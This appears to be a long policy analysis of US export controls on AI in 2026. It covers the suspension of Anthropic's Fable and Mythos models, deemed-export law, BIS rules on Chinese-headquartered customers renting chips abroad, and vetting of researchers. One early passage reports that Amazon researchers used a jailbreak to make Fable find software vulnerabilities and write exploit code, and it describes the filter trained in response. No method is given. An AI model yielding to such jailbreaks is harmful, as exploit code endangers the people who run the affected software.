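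Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models stayed available. Businesses had to find out which of their products depended on Fable. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to check for indirect use as well as direct logins, because internal tools could send a foreign employee's request to the model unnoticed (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Allied countries that used Mythos for cyber defence also lost access, according to Axios (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

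The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, as the company confirmed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) called them non-citizen employees, which is slightly too broad because the legal definition of a foreign person excludes green-card holders. Anthropic did not publish how many people were affected. Rozenshtein pointed out that the order might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

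That problem was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

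Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but it described its tests in some detail, while the government published much less. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and had not needed approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). He referred questions about the analysis to the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing. According to Anthropic, researchers at the centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

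The government withdrew the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees, but Fable remained restricted. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

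Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. In the same weeks, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

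### Whether using a model is an export

A person who asks Fable a question never sees its weights, source code or design. The question goes to Anthropic's computers, which send back an answer, much as a data centre runs a training job and returns the results. If running a job on a chip does not release chip technology, asking a model a question probably does not release the model.

One of the government's two possible replies is that users might obtain some of what the weights contain through distillation. They would do this by collecting enough of a model's answers and training another model on them. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like source code from object code, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. Harvard Law Review uses this comparison to argue that access is not a release just because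 laborious extraction is possible, and the argument seems right under the present wording.

The other reply is that some answers are themselves technology. Instructions for building a controlled cyberweapon could qualify as information necessary to develop it, whoever or whatever wrote them. This is the stronger argument, but it would justify controlling only particular answers. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, including their help with recipes and homework. A ban that broad makes sense only if Anthropic's filters cannot separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they could.

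Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have argued that Fable was already "published" and so outside the EAR. That argument looks doubtful, because software counts as published when its owner makes it available without restricting further distribution, and Anthropic had sold access to Fable while keeping the weights secret.

Within a week, members of Congress questioned the restriction's legal basis in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A legal-technology company sued on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the restriction a week later. The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill's passage as a sign that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover such use.

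### Nationality as a measure of risk

American chip controls had mostly depended on where a chip was going and, from 2023, on who owned the company that bought it. The June directive depended on whether the user was a foreigner. Mei would have lost access in Beijing, Singapore or Illinois, whether she worked for a Chinese group or an American university, and so would a Canadian at Anthropic's headquarters. Read literally, though, the order did not cover American citizens who worked for a Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary, because a company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person. BIS's chip rules, by contrast, would treat that subsidiary as Chinese.

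The directive was also cruder than the ordinary deemed-export rule, under which a company checks whether the technology could go to the person's home country. Lutnick required a licence for every country, so a company needed one for a Briton just as it did for a Russian.

The case for considering nationality is strongest when a person will learn something that nobody can take back. A chip engineer who returns home keeps what she knows, so requiring a licence before she sees the design may be the last chance to control that knowledge. Her home government may also be able to pressure her or her relatives, however honest she is. A passport is also easier to check than a chain of ownership. The developer in the Malaysian hard-drive case could register a new company with local directors more easily than its engineers could change citizenship.

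Nationality is nonetheless a weak guide to what a person will do. A rule based on it covers many people who pose no threat and exempts anyone with the right papers. Qi Yuan, who runs the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, is an American citizen, so such a rule would let him use a model that was closed to a Danish climate scientist. BIS's own exceptions for foreign firms reflect the same doubt, since they take account of an employee's travel, income and business links. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that American laboratories should vet people by risk and keep recruiting abroad.

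Checking nationality is also less practical for a widely used AI model. A chip company that wants to show a design to 30 engineers can check their passports and study the difficult cases. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had never had to prove their nationality to use a website.

The jailbreak also had little to do with nationality. An American criminal could have typed the same requests as a foreign spy, and would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. Lutnick restricted foreigners because he was using export law, which does not treat a disclosure to an American inside the United States as an export.

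## US rules on Chinese-headquartered customers abroad

The order to Anthropic depended on each user's nationality, whereas BIS's rules on rented chips depend on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Until November 2026, BIS mostly let Chinese groups rent advanced chips abroad, because it had long held that selling computing time is not an export.

### Why renting was lawful

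In a January 2009 advisory opinion, a reply to a company's question about how the rules apply, BIS took the view that the EAR do not cover running a customer's job on a provider's own machines. The EAR cover goods, software and technology, and the provider sends the customer none of these. If the job's output contained controlled technology, the customer would be the exporter.

The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. BIS similarly reasoned that a foreigner could use software on an American server without an export taking place, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

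The opinion predated the controls on AI chips by more than 13 years. After October 2022, Nvidia needed a licence to ship a single H100 to Shenzhen, but under the opinion a data centre in Singapore could let a Shenzhen company use 10,000 of them without a US licence. Americans still could not knowingly support certain foreign military-intelligence services or programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, whether with computing or anything else.

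### The May 2025 guidance on military and weapons training

BIS began to qualify this freedom on 13 May 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists several steps that BIS announced that day, including its decision to abandon the AI Diffusion Rule and a warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law. BIS also issued a policy statement on training AI models for companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. It described three situations that could require a licence if the people involved knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence:

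- An exporter sells advanced chips to a foreign cloud company that will use them to train the model.
- A cloud company that already has the chips starts using them to train the model.
- An American person or company supports the training, for example under a service contract.

The statement covered few ordinary leases. A supplier could believe that ByteDance's and INF Tech's models had civilian purposes and continue serving both companies. An army might later find a general language model useful, but BIS would have had to show that the supplier knew of the military purpose when it sold the chips or provided the computing.

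In its example of a cloud company that already has its chips, BIS indicated that a new use for an installed chip could require a licence even if the chip never moves. Eighteen months later, it applied the same idea to commercial training.

### The May 2026 guidance on ultimate parents

The guidance of 31 May 2026 dealt with purchases. Exporters were unsure whether the November 2023 licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent still applied after the Diffusion Rule ended, and BIS confirmed that it did.

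The Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement only for the most capable chips, leaving it where it was for a less capable group. If the part that moved had lapsed, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore would have needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for the best ones. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) likewise describes the requirement as still fully in force.

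BIS was partly responsible for the confusion. It had announced the end of the Diffusion Rule in a press release, but the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO, Congress's audit agency, to determine the press release's legal status. The law firm Pillsbury says companies were left to judge the risks themselves.

In the guidance, BIS wrote that "bona fide operators" who otherwise complied with the EAR could continue to use and service their chips "until further notice". It did not tell data centres to evict Chinese tenants. BIS also pointed readers to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which suggests it thought some exporters had already shipped chips without the necessary licence.

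### How the November 2026 rule reaches rented chips

The BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for some chip exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A supplier needs one if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position considerably without entirely overturning it.

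The condition is in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. BIS now uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because a presidential order changed the official term. The control covers advanced chips, computers that contain them, and associated software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which BIS controls separately.

BIS worded the control broadly to deal with intermediaries. It covers "direct or indirect access", so a data centre cannot avoid it by renting servers to a local reseller that it knows will rent them to Alibaba. It also covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so it would probably apply to a Singaporean contractor that trained a model on Alibaba's behalf, even if nobody at Alibaba had a login.

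The EAR can also apply to Nvidia's chips when the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, because the rules cover some goods made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has kept the worldwide scope of that provision for advanced chips. Foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts are normally exempt from the EAR, but BIS has removed that exemption for products containing covered chips. A covered American chip therefore remains controlled after a foreign company builds it into a server.

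#### What a supplier has to know

The EAR defines "knowledge" broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a supplier consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more.

In the INF Tech deal, Aivres found the Chinese customer before it sold the servers to Indosat, so it would clearly have had knowledge under the new rule. The Malaysian hard-drive case is less clear, because the developer used a local company with Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. A supplier that saw the offshore parent and asked no questions could be accused of avoiding the answer, but one that asked, received convincing false papers and had no other warning might lack knowledge.

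BIS also requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This inquiry is broader than the licence test. A data centre would have to identify a Chinese minority shareholder in a Singaporean start-up, but the start-up might not count as Chinese under the licence test, because its headquarters and ultimate parent could both be in Singapore.

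#### When the customer changes later

If a data centre in Johor buys chips for Malaysian customers and a year later rents 1,000 H100s to Alibaba, the rental would need a US licence even though the chips don't move. The 2018 export-control statute defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, and BIS applies the licence requirement to such changes. The owner, the operator or any other party making the transfer must get the licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if whoever has the chips took no part in the original sale. A company that bought the data centre from its first owner would therefore have the same duty.

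### How many chips reach the threshold

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work with short numbers on the same scale as chips that work with long ones.

Computing becomes "significant" above a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so reaching the threshold takes about 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. Nvidia rates its newer B200 at about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second, a TPP of 36,000, so 334 chips, or 42 servers, exceed the threshold.

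Most known leases are far above this level. The figures below are based on the assumptions that INF Tech's Blackwell chips score the same as a B200 and that the unnamed developer's servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s.

| Customer | Chips | Combined TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical academic project | 32 B200s | 1.2 million | 0.1 |
| Unnamed developer in Malaysia | 2,400 H100s | 38 million | 3.2 |
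| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwells | 83 million | 6.9 |
| Tencent's deal in Japan | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 1,296 million | 108 |

The threshold is low enough to obstruct the training of large models. The 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 had a combined TPP about ten times the threshold. A cluster of 333 B200s, just below the threshold, would need more than two and a half years to do the same work. It would need about 13 months to repeat Beam's pretraining, even if a B200 were as fast as the chips Reflection used. Both periods exceed the roughly nine months that Epoch AI considers the limit for a worthwhile run. But the cluster would be plenty for adjusting an existing model, training a smaller one or serving a modest number of users.

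TPP measures computing speed, not total computing. A Chinese company that rented 10,000 H100s for one day would exceed the threshold, while one that rented 700 for a year would stay below it despite doing about 25 times as much computing. Using speed is understandable because an operator can count chips before it signs a lease but cannot know how heavily the customer will use them.

#### Linked data centres

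Because an operator could split a large customer's computing among several sites, BIS adds together the computing at "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites with 400 H100s each would together exceed the threshold only if they were linked.

Splitting a customer's computing between independent sites would also make those sites less useful for one large training run, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would be less of an obstacle for a company with many smaller jobs, which could use 700 H100s at each of eight sites for a different model.

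BIS is less clear about how to count several customers at one site. It refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, each is far below the threshold, but together they exceed it. A limit per customer would suit the aim of preventing large training runs, while a combined limit would be harder to evade with shell companies. Morrison Foerster identifies how BIS adds up computing as a key issue for industry comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The firm also suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest.

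### Licences, exceptions and the February deadline

Under the rule, BIS will review applications case by case, so it could approve a Chinese company's lease and attach conditions. It had already used conditions to influence remote access. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that, under the January 2026 policy on direct sales to China, exporters had to make sure the chips' recipients screened their own customers and remote users.

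That January policy is in tension with the new rule. BIS now considers applications to export chips with a TPP below 21,000, including the H200, to China. About 570 chips just below that limit would reach the new rule's threshold. A supplier may therefore apply for a licence to send such chips to a Chinese company in China, while a data centre may need a licence to let the same company use them in Malaysia. BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) lists a 25% tariff, a volume limit and third-party testing among the terms for sales to China, so buying the chips is not necessarily easier than using them abroad.

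Commercial recommender systems do not require the end-use licence. This exception matters a great deal to ByteDance, which uses such a system to choose videos for TikTok's users. But a cluster that ranks videos during the day could train a language model at night. BIS's summary of the rule does not explain how to count a cluster that does both, or whether the chips used for recommendations count towards the threshold.

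Data centres that were already providing significant computing to Chinese-headquartered companies can continue for now, but BIS says they must "obtain" a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. Applying on the last day would therefore not be enough. Data centres without one by then "face future export restrictions", which threaten their supply of new chips more than they penalise the use of old ones. This could still be effective, since a data centre that cannot buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will struggle to keep its other customers.

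There is separate relief for suppliers whose chips were already in transit. Morrison Foerster describes a 30-day exemption for shipments that meet certain conditions.

#### The five countries

The new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil is separate from the threshold. A supplier needs a licence to send even one covered chip to a Malaysian company in Malaysia, regardless of the eventual user's nationality. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

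American-headquartered companies are exempt from this destination requirement if the supplier reports the transaction, but not from section 744.24. That section applies to an American cloud company in Johor that rents a large cluster to Alibaba just as it applies to a Malaysian one. The table shows how the two requirements combine for newly shipped chips.

| Data centre and customer | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customer? |
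|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Johor, 1,000 H100s for a Malaysian bank | Yes | No |
| American company in Johor, 1,000 H100s for a Malaysian bank | No, but the supplier reports the shipment | No |
| American company in Johor, 1,000 H100s for Alibaba | No, but the supplier reports the shipment | Yes |
| Japanese company in Osaka, 15,000 B200s for Tencent | No | Yes |

The Malaysian company in the first row has no Chinese connection, but its supplier needs permission that it wouldn't need to supply the company's American competitor.

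### What the rule means for individual researchers

Section 744.24 applies to chips and the companies they serve, and BIS's summary does not mention the nationality of the people who log in.

Suppose that Mei, who trains models for a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore, takes a job at an American company's office there. The computing she uses now goes to a company with American headquarters, so section 744.24 does not restrict it. She could train a model on 5,000 B200s and visit Beijing the following week. The deemed-export rule would matter only if her new employer showed her controlled technology. If she secretly ran jobs for her old employer, however, the American company could be providing indirect access to a Chinese group. Whether it had broken the rule would depend on how much computing she passed on and what the company knew.

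A Singaporean who takes over Mei's old job is in the opposite position, because the employer's ultimate parent is still in Beijing. If the subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s for language models, the data centre or its supplier needs a licence. A lease of 700 chips would not need one, unless the data centre had to include other Chinese customers' chips in the total.

The rules are harder to apply to a visiting scholar, such as a researcher employed by a university in Beijing who spends a year at a university in Singapore. The scholar can probably use the host's machines without triggering section 744.24, because the host is headquartered in Singapore and a typical academic project uses far less computing than the threshold. However, the host's suppliers must now obtain licences for new chips.

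The rules are harder to apply if the two universities run a joint laboratory with a large cluster, because some of that computing may be "for" the university in Beijing. BIS refers only to "companies" in its summary, which would exclude a university, but uses the broader word "entity" in its fuller explanation, which clearly covers one. BIS has long treated showing technology to someone on sabbatical as showing it to their home employer, but it does not say in its summary whether lending that person computing time has the same effect. A cautious university would ask BIS before giving a Chinese partner a large share of a cluster, and would separately check whether the partner was on the Entity List.

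A start-up that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore may fall outside the control if it has no parent company in China. But moving a business is harder than registering an office, as Manus found. BIS's summary gives no test for whether the control covers a start-up with a registered office in Singapore, a chief executive living in Shanghai and engineers in both cities.

Read literally, the licence requirement might not cover the start-up if a founder living in Shanghai directly owns 80% of the Singaporean company, because the requirement refers to an "ultimate parent company" and the founder is a person, not a company with a headquarters. It would cover the start-up if the founder held the shares through a Shanghai company. The data centre must ask about the shareholding even when the founder owns it directly, because it has to investigate control by persons in China. BIS could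 apply the requirement to direct ownership as well by treating the place from which the founder runs the business as its headquarters.

### Were the earlier leases legal?

The February deadline covers continuing service. It does not settle whether a data centre broke the law by serving Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's position on that question could be challenged.

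Considerable evidence supports the operators' view that earlier rules did not prohibit this business. BIS told the industry in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. In October 2023 it asked the public how it should deal with customers who trained powerful models through cloud services, which suggests that existing rules did not already cover them. The May 2025 statement concerned only training for weapons or military intelligence. BIS describes the November control as "new" and as an extension of existing ones. Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said China had exploited such loopholes for years. His remark is not a legal opinion, but the word "loophole" suggests that the practice was not already forbidden.

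Under the 2023 requirement, as BIS summarised it in May 2026, a supplier needs a licence when chips are "for" a company with a Chinese parent. An official could argue against the operators that the chips were for the tenant from the beginning, whoever owned them. Indosat bought its servers after INF Tech had signed a contract to use them, and Aolani planned to order chips that ByteDance would use.

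But the EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and a remote tenant uses the chips without receiving them. If "for" included tenants, the new threshold would also be largely pointless, because any chip bought for a Chinese tenant would already have needed a licence, even if the tenant rented only ten. The operators therefore seem to have the better argument, especially if they bought chips for a general cloud service and later found Chinese customers. An operator that bought a whole cluster to one Chinese company's order has a weaker case.

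The May 2026 BIS guidance allowed operators to continue only if they were acting in good faith and otherwise complied with the EAR. An operator that had helped to conceal a Chinese buyer therefore could not rely on the guidance.

### BIS's authority over chips already abroad

BIS has clear legal authority over new exports. The 2018 statute lets it control goods according to their end use, and it has long refused or restricted shipments because of what the buyer planned to do. BIS can require a company that wants Nvidia's next chip to accept conditions on who will use it.

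The question is harder for a chip that a Malaysian company bought lawfully in 2024. BIS can point to the statute's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use even if the item does not move. The company can argue that the chip's use has not changed, because it bought the chip to sell computing and still sells computing. On that view, taking on a new customer does not transfer the chip, just as taking in a new guest does not transfer a hotel. The words "end use" support BIS's reading, since training a Chinese company's language model is a different use from processing a Malaysian bank's records, but BIS's own opinions support the company's reading.

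A court may not settle this soon. The 2018 statute exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal regulations. A company can still raise constitutional objections, argue that BIS exceeded its powers, or defend itself against a penalty. But most operators also have a commercial reason not to sue BIS, which decides whether they can buy more chips.

BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS still issued the rule in its own name, so its authorship alone is unlikely to invalidate it. The practical difficulty is interpreting it. According to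 GAO, the Commerce Department alone is responsible for investigating violations of the EAR and enforcing the regulations. Companies will therefore take their questions about headquarters, universities and linked data centres to officials whose department did not write the text.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove much of the doubt by giving BIS explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, Introl reports. The bill would add remote access to the activities BIS can regulate under the 2018 statute, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

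The bill would make the clearest difference inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies only if there is an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. If an American cloud company buys chips for a data centre in Virginia and rents them to a customer in Shenzhen, none of these seems to have occurred, and the 2009 opinion still protects the service. A Chinese company that cannot renew its lease in Johor might therefore look for one in Virginia. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to the chips wherever they were.

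The same power could affect individual researchers more directly. BIS could require a licence for remote access by particular people or institutions, or for particular uses, regardless of who owns the customer or whether it rents 760 chips. A scholar in Beijing with an account on an American university's machine could then need a licence. BIS would still have to write such a rule, since the bill gives it the authority but leaves the details to it.

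While the bill is pending, an operator that challenges the November rule can cite the House vote as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. BIS can reply that it regulates the chips, not the access. Courts also tend to give little weight to unenacted bills.

No Senate vote has been reported. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, more than six weeks before existing data centres need their licences. If the Senate has not passed the bill by then, supporters will have to reintroduce it, and BIS will have to rely on the 2018 statute when it decides the first applications.

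## How data centres, laboratories and universities check who the user is

To comply with the November 2026 rule, a data centre in Johor has to know whether a Chinese company is behind its tenant. Universities and AI laboratories have a similar problem with the people they admit. All of them can check the customer, the person or the workload (the job running on the chips).

### Checks on the customer

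Know-your-customer checks are the steps a supplier takes to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. For AI chips, the seller checks the data centre, the data centre checks its tenants, and a tenant that resells computing has to check its own users.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists questions a seller should ask about the customer's line of business, the address where the chips will go, and the headquarters of the customer, its parent and the end user. A cloud company should also attest that it does not let companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau use the chips to train AI models. BIS recommends a site visit or an independent audit, and extra care with data centres that can power at least 10 megawatts of servers. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at about 10 kilowatts,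 so a 10-megawatt site could run nearly 8,000 H100s. About 760 H100s are enough to reach the November 2026 threshold, and they need only about one megawatt.

Payment can also point to a hidden customer. When a company orders chips worth many times its existing hardware, as Aolani planned to, a careful seller asks where the money will come from. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to keep a written programme for identifying their customers and those customers' beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company (*BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024)). The department has not issued a final rule.

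The seller decides whether a customer's answers are good enough, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides only if the seller applies for a licence. BIS warns sellers not to "self-blind" by declining to ask, and lists red flags that call for more questions, such as a customer that won't disclose where its parent company is based.

Some of the flags also apply to many innocent companies. One is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, which is true of almost every AI company founded since then.

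The most common weakness is poor information about ownership. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. PRIA's *New Rules Snag Affiliates of Sanctioned Entities in Export Web* reports that BIS has suspended the extension until 10 January 2027. According to the research company Kharon, the stakes of several listed owners add up, so the restrictions would cover a firm in which two listed companies held 30% and 25%. BIS also treats a significant minority holding as a reason for closer checks, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Commerce Extends US Export Control Restrictions* (2025). But BIS acknowledged that some jurisdictions have "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data".

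### The user lists for H200 sales to China

The January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 to China contains some of the most detailed American customer checks. Suppose Nvidia wants to sell H200s to a Chinese company that will use some of them and rent out the rest. To qualify for case-by-case review, Nvidia has to do the following about the chips' users, according to the text BIS published:

1. Confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no barred party, such as an organisation on the Entity List, will have remote access to them.
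2. Obtain a description of the buyer's procedures for keeping barred users out, and send it to BIS.
3. Give BIS a list of the intended remote users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and of those elsewhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in one of these places.
4. Verify that the buyer and its cloud customers will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, or let barred parties use the resulting models.
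5. Describe the physical security of the buyer's site.

BIS and other agencies then approve or refuse the licence. The list of users gives officials names to look up before the chips leave the United States. A Shanghai start-up can appear on it and still rent the chips, but a university on the Entity List may not use them at all.

The list suits a buyer with a few large tenants much better than a public cloud. Almost all of a Chinese cloud company's customers may be in China, so its list could run to thousands of names and be out of date within a week. The rule sets no schedule for updating the list, though BIS could add one as a condition of the licence.

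The restriction on using the resulting models looks even harder to enforce. If ByteDance trained a chatbot on these chips and also rented some of them out, it would have to stop anyone at a listed university from using the chatbot. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June 2026, and sorting them by employer is no easier. The restriction on weights could also conflict with Chinese developers' common practice of publishing weights for anyone to download. That depends on whether "end user" in the rule means anyone who receives the weights or only someone who uses the chips.

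Most of the information comes from the buyer, which has the most to lose from a damaging answer. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but American inspectors cannot visit a data centre in China without prior arrangement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the safeguards as plausible on paper but says verifying the buyer's intentions inside China is "structurally very difficult".

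BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes for each application. That estimate seems implausibly low, since an application may include a cloud company's customer list. The law firm ArentFox Schiff expected applications only from exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply" (*BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

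The first licences were slow to produce sales. In February 2026 the US government was willing to let ByteDance buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted the draft know-your-customer (KYC) condition, according to a source quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026). Nvidia replied that "KYC is not the issue" and that the conditions had to be commercially practical. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China.

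Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). It gave no reason, so the halt does not show that the checks were unworkable. The earlier sales suggest that some buyers found the checks acceptable.

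The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of obtaining H200s for use in Shanghai, where American officials can verify very little, than for a subsidiary in Singapore.

### Checks on the person

A university or laboratory that checks an individual usually looks at citizenship, degrees, past employers, co-authors, sources of funding and links to military institutions. Much of this information comes from the person's own CV and disclosure forms, which staff compare with publications and government lists. The host institution normally makes the first decision, and a funding agency may make its own. If the job requires a deemed-export licence, BIS decides whether to grant it.

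Mistaken identity is a common problem. Many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet, so a search for "Wei Zhang" returns papers by many people. Affiliations are also easy to misread. A graduate of one of the "Seven Sons" universities may have gone on to design missiles or may only have studied undergraduate mathematics there. Checks can also miss someone who leaves a military post off a CV if nobody has published the connection.

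American agencies have started to use AI to vet researchers. The Transportation Department uses it to look for links between research-grant applicants and potential adversaries, according to Graham (2026, *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*). The Pentagon turned to AI to vet the professors it funds after a watchdog criticised its lack of staff. Experts told Sternstein (2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*) that the software could misinterpret research partnerships and so hide real espionage unless people make the final judgement.

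### The case for risk-based vetting

Khawam and Schnabel oppose both banning foreign staff from American AI laboratories and leaving them unvetted. They cite a report in The Information that officials had suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, until companies objected.

They argue that a ban would deprive the United States of the people who built its lead. They cite one estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the country in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and another that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. These figures show how much a ban would disrupt, but not how many of these researchers would leave because of a lesser restriction. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, also argues that excluding people by nationality would push talent elsewhere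 and speed up China's own development. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) reports that the White House's science strategy of August 2026 also favours attracting top foreign talent.

Leaving staff unvetted is risky because they can reach unreleased models, which are often more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. Someone who tests whether such a model can help design a biological weapon may receive controlled information in its answers. Former officials told Congress in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

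Khawam and Schnabel's alternative is a technology control plan, a set of written procedures that defence contractors and chipmakers already use to decide who may see what. They would match the depth of vetting to the harm an employee could do:

- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists.
- Staff who query unreleased models, or test them for help with weapons or cyberattacks, would face a review of their contacts, travel and financial ties abroad.
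- The few who could copy model weights or switch off safeguards would face something close to a government security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks.

If Mei, the Chinese researcher from the earlier examples, joined such a laboratory to improve its customer-service chatbot, she would get the light check. If she moved to a team that handled the weights, the laboratory would vet her again, much more thoroughly.

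Nationality would still matter under the plan. Inside the United States, licence exceptions let employers share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each Chinese employee needs a separate application and has to stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides. The policy is to refuse applications for military technology, so Khawam and Schnabel accept that a laboratory may have to keep Chinese staff out of some weapons-related tests altogether.

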